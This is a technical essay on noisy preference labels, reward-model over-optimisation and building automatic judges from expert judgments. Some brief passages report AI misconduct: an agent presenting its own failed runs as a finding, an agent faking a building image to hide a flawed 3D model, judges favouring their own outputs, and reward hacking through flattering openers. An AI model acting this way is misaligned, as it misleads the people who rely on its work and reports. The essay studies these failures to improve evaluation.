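Kappa also indicates how many extra labels the developer needs. When the observed share is near one half, its standard error after n labels is about 0.5/√n. If errors shrink the lead by a factor of 1 − 2e, the standard error has to shrink by the same factor, so n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², or 1/kappa.

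The table applies this to the kappas that Chakrabarty and colleagues found for readers judging the quality of prose, which were 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers. The last column gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting the preference with a standard statistical test.

| Kappa | Error rate | Factor 1 − 2e | A true 60% appears as | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
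| 1 | 0% | 1 | 60% | 194 |
| 0.41 | 18% | 0.64 | 56.4% | 476 |
| 0.08 | 36% | 0.28 | 52.8% | 2,450 |

The experts need about 2.4 times as many labels as perfect raters would, and the general readers about 12.5 times as many. These figures depend on several assumptions:

1. One item in each pair really is better.
2. Each of the two possible answers is correct half the time.
3. All raters in a group have the same error rate, and it is below one half.
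4. One rater's mistake does not make another's more likely.
5. The error rate is the same for every pair, whatever its features and however close the two items are.
6. The preference is weak, so the observed share is near one half with or without errors.

Real data violate most of these assumptions. If the researchers calculated kappa on choices between "human" and "AI", the answers were unbalanced, because the experts chose the human passage 73% of the time. Chance agreement would then be 61%, and a kappa of 0.41 would imply an error rate of about 13%. Some of the experts' disagreement may also reflect different standards instead of mistakes, in which case it would make more sense to train on the spread of their ratings. The multiplier is also larger for a strong preference. If the true share is 95%, raters with a kappa of 0.41 need over eight times as many labels as perfect raters to estimate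 it equally precisely, although detecting a strong preference takes few labels.

### When more labels make things worse

If the general readers had just been noisier versions of the experts, they would have chosen the human passages about 60% of the time, but they chose them 43% of the time. Random errors at a rate below one half can't turn a majority into a minority, so the general readers' choices must have depended on something in the passages, which violates the fifth assumption.

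Buying more of their labels would only make the developer more certain of a preference opposite to the experts'. With 1,000 independent labels, the 95% margin of error around 43% is about 3 percentage points. With 100,000, it is about 0.3 points.

A smaller lean can also reverse the majority. With a kappa of 0.08, a true share of 60% appears as 52.8%, so a lean of 3 points the other way is enough. With a kappa of 0.41, it takes more than 6 points. Random errors therefore let a smaller bias reverse the result, though they don't create the bias.

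### What happens when researchers add errors

Researchers measure the damage from unreliable labels by reversing some of the labels in a set of human preferences and training on the result. Wang and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels at random in a dataset of dialogues and a dataset of summaries. They trained reward models and used each to pick the best of 20 answers. They also trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. GPT-5 compared the answers from both methods with answers from the model before preference training. The table shows how often the new answers won.

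| Model and task | Method | No added errors | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, dialogue | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3B, dialogue | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3B, summaries | Reward model | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3B, summaries | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 1.7B, dialogue | Reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 1.7B, dialogue | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
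| Qwen 1.7B, summaries | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 1.7B, summaries | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Adding 20% noise lowered scores by 2 to 9 points, and adding 40% lowered them by 10 to 20. In one case, the answers the reward model picked were worse than the original model's ordinary answers.

The labels contained errors before anyone added more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset the dialogues came from, are wrong. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that the dataset's own researchers agreed with its raters only 63% of the time. By the formula above, that implies an error rate of about 25% if both groups were equally fallible, or 37% if the researchers were always right. If 25% of the labels are already wrong, reversing 20% of all labels at random raises the share to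 35%.

DPO also deteriorated steadily as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed more of the training labels in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no damage. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

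### Why some studies find little damage

Other experiments make training look much more robust, partly because they measure accuracy at picking the preferred answer. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can change little even as the gap between the scores shrinks. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and with 30% reversed it was still above 61%. But the average gap between its scores for the two answers had halved by the time 16% of labels were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at 33%. The formula predicts halving at 25% for small score differences, which falls between the two results.

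Researchers also mean different things by noise, such as random labels or reversed ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's benchmark accuracy fell only from 84% to 76% when half of its training labels were random. But a random label is right about half the time, so this is comparable to reversing a quarter of the labels, whereas reversing half of them would leave nothing to learn.

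It also matters whether the same errors recur. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code, using unit tests as the reward. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and in a random share of groups they reversed every test result. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's final performance was within 1 point of normal, and with 30% within about 2 points, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. At 40% it dropped substantially. They drew the errors afresh each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could cancel out, whereas a wrong label in a fixed dataset is wrong on every pass.

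Reversing a whole group is also relatively mild, because it either keeps or exactly inverts the ranking of the attempts. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10% of individual test results, the model's best score was 0.854, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups, though they ran the individual version only twice. They also describe a dispute over mathematics, in which Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models could learn from incorrect rewards, and Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang replied in 2026 that noise does hurt performance. Such studies are hard to compare directly because they differ in the kind and amount of error.

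### Errors that follow a pattern

How much unreliability training can absorb depends most on whether the errors are random or patterned. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels either at random or according to the answers' length, then measured how often a DPO-trained model ranked the answers correctly.

| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
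| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Depending on length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels based on length did more harm than reversing 40% at random. Raters who mistake length for depth make these length-based errors.

Errors on close pairs are harmful too. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs of answers whose scores were furthest apart or those whose scores were closest. The reward models still worked when the furthest-apart pairs were reversed, but learned almost nothing useful when the closest pairs were. Raters who can't tell two answers apart would get only about half of the close pairs wrong, so reversing all of them is harsher than ordinary confusion. It is closer to what happens when raters share a misleading rule for deciding close cases.

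Some training methods are designed to tolerate wrong labels. Wang and colleagues' method reduces the influence of any label that strongly conflicts with the model's predictions. With 40% added errors, it raised the Qwen reward model's win rate on dialogues from 43.9% to 58.2%. Luo and colleagues' method weights each label and can reverse those that look wrong. With 10% to 30% of labels reversed, it still beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, with a win rate of 53% to 55%. It flagged about 30% of the wrong labels, along with 11% to 13% of the right ones.

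Such methods have the least information to use when the two answers' true scores are close. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true scores could not reliably tell from one label whether it had been reversed. If labels are as likely to be reversed as not, that person's chance of error is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the true score difference and e ≈ 2.718. The chance is 12% for a difference of 2 and 38% for a difference of 0.5.

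These methods also give less weight to labels that contradict the general pattern in the data. Like Dawid and Skene's method, they can therefore reinforce a bias that most raters share and discard the labels of the few who recognise the quality. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Dr.DPO beat ordinary DPO at every level of random error. But when 40% of labels were reversed according to length, its accuracy was 44.9%, worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing.

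### A few expert labels or many cheap ones

If errors are random and preferences are weak, a label from the experts, whose kappa is 0.41, is worth 0.41 perfect labels, and a label from general readers, whose kappa is 0.08, is worth 0.08. One expert label is therefore worth about five from general readers. The table shows what $17,500 buys if each judgment takes ten minutes.

| Raters | Hourly rate | Labels | Worth in perfect labels |
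|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $105 | 1,000 | 410 |
| General readers | $31 | 3,387 | 271 |
| General readers | $15 | 7,000 | 560 |

The experts are better value at the second rate but not at the third, so random error alone doesn't always justify paying for them. A developer with access to very cheap raters might reasonably do without experts.

If general readers instead prefer endings that spell everything out, collecting more of their labels will not show that unstated endings are better. A majority vote over 100 expert labels, costing $1,750, would correctly favor unstated endings almost nine times in ten.

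Results on real datasets also favour quality over volume. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set hardly helped, while adding checked ones steadily improved the results. Its annotators' labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70 each, but specialists can cost far more. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), experts in mathematics and college-level subjects earned $250 an hour, or about $42 for a ten-minute judgment.

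Correcting existing labels may be cheaper than buying new ones. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a reward model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in another. Models trained on the altered labels improved more than models trained on the originals, which suggests that the reward model corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Gehrmann (2025) observes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best human labels can improve them further.

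A developer can also split the budget between cheap and expensive labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) formalizes this as a problem where some items get only a cheap preference label and others also get a more expensive label. For subtle qualities, general readers could label every pair, and experts could label a random sample of the same pairs. Comparing the two sets of labels on that sample would show whether the groups tend to have the same preferences and, if not, which features they judge differently. The developer could then keep the cheap labels only for the kinds of pairs on which the groups broadly agree.

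### Over-optimisation

A reward model may rank finished chatbots correctly and still work poorly for training one. Suppose it gives an extra point to any answer that opens by praising the user's question. If two finished chatbots each do this in 5% of their answers, both average scores are 0.05 too high, and the comparison between them is still fair.

Suppose a developer trains one of these chatbots on the reward model's scores. Answers that open with praise score higher, so training makes them more common, until nearly every answer opens that way. The average score rises by almost a full point although the answers are no better, and they may be worse if the praise replaces something useful. In this problem, called over-optimisation, training pushes a model towards whatever outputs the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare when the developer tested the reward model.

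Gehrmann makes a related distinction between two ways of testing a scoring method. A system-level test checks whether the method ranks whole systems correctly, and a segment-level test checks whether it ranks individual outputs correctly. A method can do well on the system-level test and badly on the segment-level test, because errors on individual outputs partly cancel out in an average. This matters for training, which relies on the scores of individual outputs.

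Random error in the scores wastes effort but does not by itself make the answers worse. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many answers, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals the reliability of the scores, provided that quality and error are unrelated and both follow bell curves. With a reliability of 0.4, an answer picked this way that scores 2 points above average is about 0.8 points better than average. Quality falls only if the reward model overrates particular kinds of bad answer.

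Scores that rise without any rise in quality are a warning sign that the training signal is too unreliable. In Wu's experiment, reward models chose the best of up to 64 answers. When half the training labels were reversed, the scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but the chosen answers were no better than random ones according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when a small language model judged code by predicting test results instead of running the tests. The judge's scores went up while the code, after an early peak, got worse. The code's best result was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.900 with real tests.

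Leo Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023 by using a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, its true score at first rose with the square root of the distance, then levelled off or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the number of comparisons affects the achievable gain. For a simplified model of the problem, they proved that it grows roughly as

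√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Because of the logarithm, the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Leaving constants aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. It still fitted well when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. But a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the labels and the true scores, so the experiment can't show what happens when raters are biased.

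A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark is also a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models with benchmark scores between 55.5 and 68.5. The language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one was trained with the reward model that had the lowest benchmark score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks often contain outputs unlike those the reward model has to score during training.

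A developer can therefore have experts who can't see the scores regularly compare new outputs with earlier ones. If the reward keeps rising but the experts no longer prefer the newer outputs, the developer can stop training, return to the last version they preferred, and collect new labels on the outputs the reward model overrated.

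## Building an automatic judge from expert judgments

Experts can judge a few thousand items at most, but one of the training runs described below needed scores for more than 600,000 outputs. Even at a minute each, scoring them would take an expert over 10,000 hours. Developers therefore use a small number of expert judgments to build an automatic judge that scores the rest. They can train the judge on experts' edits, give it the experts' standards in writing, or have it apply an expert rubric whose scores serve directly as the reward.

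### Learning from writers' edits

The LAMP corpus contains 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers corrected, making about eight edits in each. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used the corpus to train a reward model for writing quality. They assumed that each edited paragraph was better than the original, and they had quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. They turned each of the 1,000 training pairs into four examples, two that compared the paragraphs, one in each order, and two that gave a single paragraph with its score.

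They tested the reward model on 4,729 pairs from five datasets. The table compares its accuracy with that of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and the AI-text detector Pangram.

| What the pairs compare | Who judged them | Pairs | Reward model | o1 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human passages | Experts | 1,120 | 99.8% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Long stories, by AI or people | Experts | 144 | 80.6% | 67.4% | 72.6% |
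| AI paragraphs, edited or not | Experts | 1,206 | 72.6% | 39.8% | 56.5% |
| Two human passages | Experts | 300 | 67.3% | 68.7% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers | Crowd | 1,959 | 51.0% | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3% | 51.7% | 65.0% |

The average of 74.3% counts each dataset equally, and would be about 70% if every pair counted equally. The reward model did best at choosing human passages over AI ones, but Pangram did that perfectly without judging quality. When people had written both passages, the reward model was no better than o1, which had never seen the writers' edits. Much of what the reward model learned is therefore probably how to recognise unedited AI prose.

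That can still help a developer improve AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues had two AI models write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, trained on the LAMP edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. Nine professional writers ranked this revision against the draft and a randomly chosen revision. The average rank was 1.58 for the reward model's pick, 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft.

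Overall, the writers preferred the version that the reward model scored higher 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores were more than one point apart. An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was more than three points. A developer could therefore rely on the reward model when the gap is large and send close pairs to an expert.

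An automatic judge is also limited by the range of work it was trained on. LAMP contains no paragraphs that people wrote from scratch, so the team added 180 to the training data before using the reward model to compare AI models with published authors. They scored every paragraph by an award-winning author 10 and every paragraph by a published student 7.5. Nobody scored these paragraphs individually, so the reward model may have learned to recognise prize-winners' style instead of what makes one of their paragraphs better than another.

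### Turning interviews into standards

An edit shows what an expert would change but not why. Forum AI instead asks experts to explain their judgments and turns the explanations into instructions for an automatic judge. Goldfarb and colleagues describe the process:

1. Senior experts assess the same AI outputs in interviews and explain their reasoning.
2. A small team looks for steps that the experts have in common and drafts written standards.
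3. Other experts apply the standards independently. If they keep disagreeing about a standard, the team revises it.
4. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements, which produces a set of agreed labels. When the disagreement runs deep, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.
5. Engineers adjust the automatic judge until its labels match the agreed ones as closely as possible. They may not change the standards at this stage.

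The restriction in the last step is important because, if engineers could rewrite the standards, they could raise agreement by redefining the quality as whatever the automatic judge can detect.

Forum AI first applied the method to chatbots' answers about the news. One judge sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. Another assesses whether an answer is neutral for the request it responds to. A one-sided answer counts as neutral if the user asked for the case in favour of a policy, but if the user asked whether the government should adopt the policy, the answer has to present both sides.

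For each standard, two experts who had not helped write it labelled a set of new items. The table gives their alpha (agreement corrected for chance) and the automatic judge's F1 against the final labels.

| Standard | Items | Alpha between experts | F1 of automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | About 150 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control | About 150 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | About 160 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
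| Political lean | About 100 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a judge flags ten outlets, eight of them correctly, and misses eight others it should have flagged, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Each figure in the table is an average of the F1 scores for each category, with common categories weighted more heavily. Unlike alpha, this average doesn't correct for chance. If 10% of outlets were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged anything would still score 0.85. The table therefore can't show that the automatic judge is more reliable than the experts, even where the judge's figure is higher.

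The type of a source is also easier to judge than most subtle qualities, because anyone can look up whether an outlet is a scholarly journal or a shop. Political lean is closer to a subtle quality, and the experts fell just short of the team's threshold of 0.67 when judging it. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have produced different labels. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the method, since it offers such evaluations to customers.

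Forum AI compared its source judge with two that AI coding agents had built from a brief description of the task. Agreement with experts about which sources were bad (kappa) was 0.79 for Forum AI's judge and 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. But the coding agents didn't have the standards that defined a bad source, so the comparison shows that an automatic judge needs those standards but doesn't show that only experts could have written them.

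Even Forum AI's judge did much worse on whole answers than on single sources. Its ranking of sources correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.76, but its ranking of answers by their overall sourcing correlated at only 0.37. The lower figure is the relevant one for training, because a developer would usually need a score for the whole answer.

A simple automatic grader may be enough if the standards it applies are good. RAND, an American research organisation, tested several kinds of automatic grader and found that giving a model a single rubric reduced errors more than complicated pipelines did. In several cases, this method was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders.

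### An expert rubric as the reward

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard used a rubric directly to train a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find better passages. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria, and an automatic judge scored every rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each.

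| Criterion | Weight | Example score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Keeps names, dates and other key details | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Adds terms that narrow the search | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.625 |

They then combined this total with a search score, which rose when more of the top passages contained the answer and when those passages ranked higher.

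A graded reward like this one also gives the training algorithm more to learn from than a pass or a fail. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write eight versions of each question and compares each version's reward with the group's average. If all eight get the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. When each version passes with probability p, the chance of this is

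p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

For a question with a 10% pass rate, that is 43%. Bansal and colleagues found that the problem was much worse in practice. The table shows how often the eight rewards differed and how often the top three passages contained the answer after training.

| Reward used in training | Groups with different rewards | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% |
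| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded search score gave the algorithm differences to learn from but did not improve on the original questions. Adding the rubric raised the success rate by about two points, and the gain held at all three weights the team tried for it. Two other automatic judges, which had no access to the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher, so the model had not just learned to score well with the judge used to train it.

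The experiment is weaker evidence about expert judgment than its title suggests. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers, and not from finance. The team also wrote the rubric from a sample of rewrites and then checked it on the same sample. The comparison did not include a rubric written without experts, and an engineer might well have thought of criteria such as keeping the names and dates without their help.

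### Validating an automatic judge

A developer should keep the test items out of both the automatic judge's training and the writing of its rubric, and should have new experts label them. People who wrote the rubric remember what they meant by it, so they may agree with one another about cases that the text leaves unclear.

The standard for an automatic judge is again how well the experts agree with one another. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* reports that in GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, an automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI made the same comparison for HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical conversations, and found that its automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

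A five-point gap in agreement can mean a larger gap in accuracy. The earlier formula for inferring accuracy from agreement, with the same assumptions, implies that experts who agree with each other 71% of the time are each right 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right only 75% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with each expert 82% of the time, so agreement between experts is a useful comparison but not an upper limit.

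An overall agreement figure can also hide lower agreement on the cases that matter most. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, agreement was highest on the work of weaker models, which was easy to tell from human work. The judge therefore needs retesting when the model improves, as a panel of raters does.

Each validation takes expert time, which can cost as much as $500 an hour for an oncologist. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, found a way to use less of it by choosing carefully which items the experts label:

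1. The automatic judge and several other language models score all the items.
2. The developer calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models across the whole set.
3. A computer draws 20 random samples of the size that the developer can afford, and picks the one in which this agreement is closest to the figure for the whole set.
4. Experts label only that sample, and the developer uses their labels to estimate how well the judge agrees with experts.

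On average, this reduced the error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with picking items at random. The developer could get an equally good estimate with 32.5% fewer labels, or about 135 instead of 200. The method assumes that a sample typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with experts. If that is false, the method may do no better than random selection. It is also designed to estimate average agreement, so a developer who wants to find rare, serious mistakes has to look for them separately.

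### Good writing without obvious mistakes

Reward models often score over 90% on standard benchmarks, where the worse answer may contain a factual error or ignore the instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests them on pairs in which neither text has an obvious fault. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by AI models and ranging from poems to advertisements. The team first removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the instructions. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

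Four standard reward models, which output only a score, chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen general language models, used as judges without special training, averaged 53.9%. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing did best, with 81.8% accuracy on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones.

The successful model's training may have mattered more than its reasoning. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative quality may require reasoning before a verdict, but two other reward models that reason first got only 57% and 62.5% of the English pairs right, and general models designed to reason did no better than the rest.

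Some of the paper's figures also need careful interpretation. Two of the four ordinary reward models have the same English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, though leaving out one of the two raises the average only to 53.5%. One of the other two models was right on 62.6% of the English pairs, which is far above chance for 1,200 pairs. The paper emphasises one model's drop to 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but this was probably two correct answers out of 11, since nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh.

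The lengths were not closely matched either. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the others. These figures would have been nearly equal if the two texts in each pair had been close in length. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. The results still show that a reward model's success at spotting errors is poor evidence that it can recognise good writing.

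### Right for the wrong reasons

An automatic judge can also choose the better answer without identifying what makes it better. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, each under 100 characters. An expert preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. The expert also noted that the second answer did not mention playing in advance.

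OpenAI's o3-mini chose the second answer too, but it praised the emoji, the clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" without checking whether the advertisements were that short. It gave none of the expert's four reasons, whereas the larger o3 gave three. A reward model that judged this way could train a chatbot to label advertisements as under the limit even when they are too long.

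To measure this, Wang and colleagues split experts' written explanations into separate reasons and asked 19 models for their five most important reasons for each choice. Another language model matched these to the experts' reasons, using each reason only once so that one vague remark could not match several. o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. Even the best models gave only about 40% of them.

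The other 60% of the judgment may still be right. A model may give a good reason that the expert left out, and experts' stated reasons are not always what led to their choice. However, a judge that reaches the right verdict but misses most of the faults experts noticed is more likely to fail on new kinds of answer.

The team then trained a judge to give the experts' reasons as well as the right verdict. The reward was zero for a wrong verdict. For a right one, it depended on how many of the experts' reasons the judge gave and how early it listed them. Suppose an expert gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. One out of one reason is right at the first match and two out of three at the second, so the reward is

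(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the matches come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. After this training, the judge gave 37% of the experts' reasons, up from 25%, while training on verdicts alone lowered that share. The new judge was also more accurate than one trained only on verdicts, by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another. Using it to train a chatbot improved the chatbot's creative writing score by 7%. Recording experts' reasons can therefore improve an automatic judge, provided the reasons point to something in the text.

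### Models that prefer their own work

Most automatic judges are language models, and they tend to favour the kind of work that language models produce. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of AI and human passages, experts always preferred the human one, but GPT-4o chose it only 7.5% of the time. In one case, a language model preferred its own version of a restaurant scene, which it praised for "emotional depth", to the original by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature.

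The problem persists with better models. The GDPval grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* describes this pattern as self-bias.

Models can also misjudge their own work while producing it. The research group Epoch AI had six recent models do tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An earlier summary, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that misses such a flaw in its own work may also miss it when grading someone else's.

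An automatic judge was also too generous on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects as well as a professional. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The automatic judge's figures were almost three times as high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times as high for Claude Opus 4.8. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, although its 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which current AI agents do badly.

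The automatic judge nevertheless ranked the AI models in the right order. A developer could therefore use such a judge to choose between two versions of a model, but not to decide whether either is good enough to replace a professional.

Using a judge from another company only partly helps, because models from different companies share many habits. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, chose the human passage in only 31.5% of the pairs on which GPT-4o did so badly. A more direct check is to include pairs in the validation set that compare human work with the judge's own output, some in which experts prefer the human work and some in which they don't. A judge that recognises quality will choose the human work only in the first group, while one that favours AI prose will choose its own output in both.
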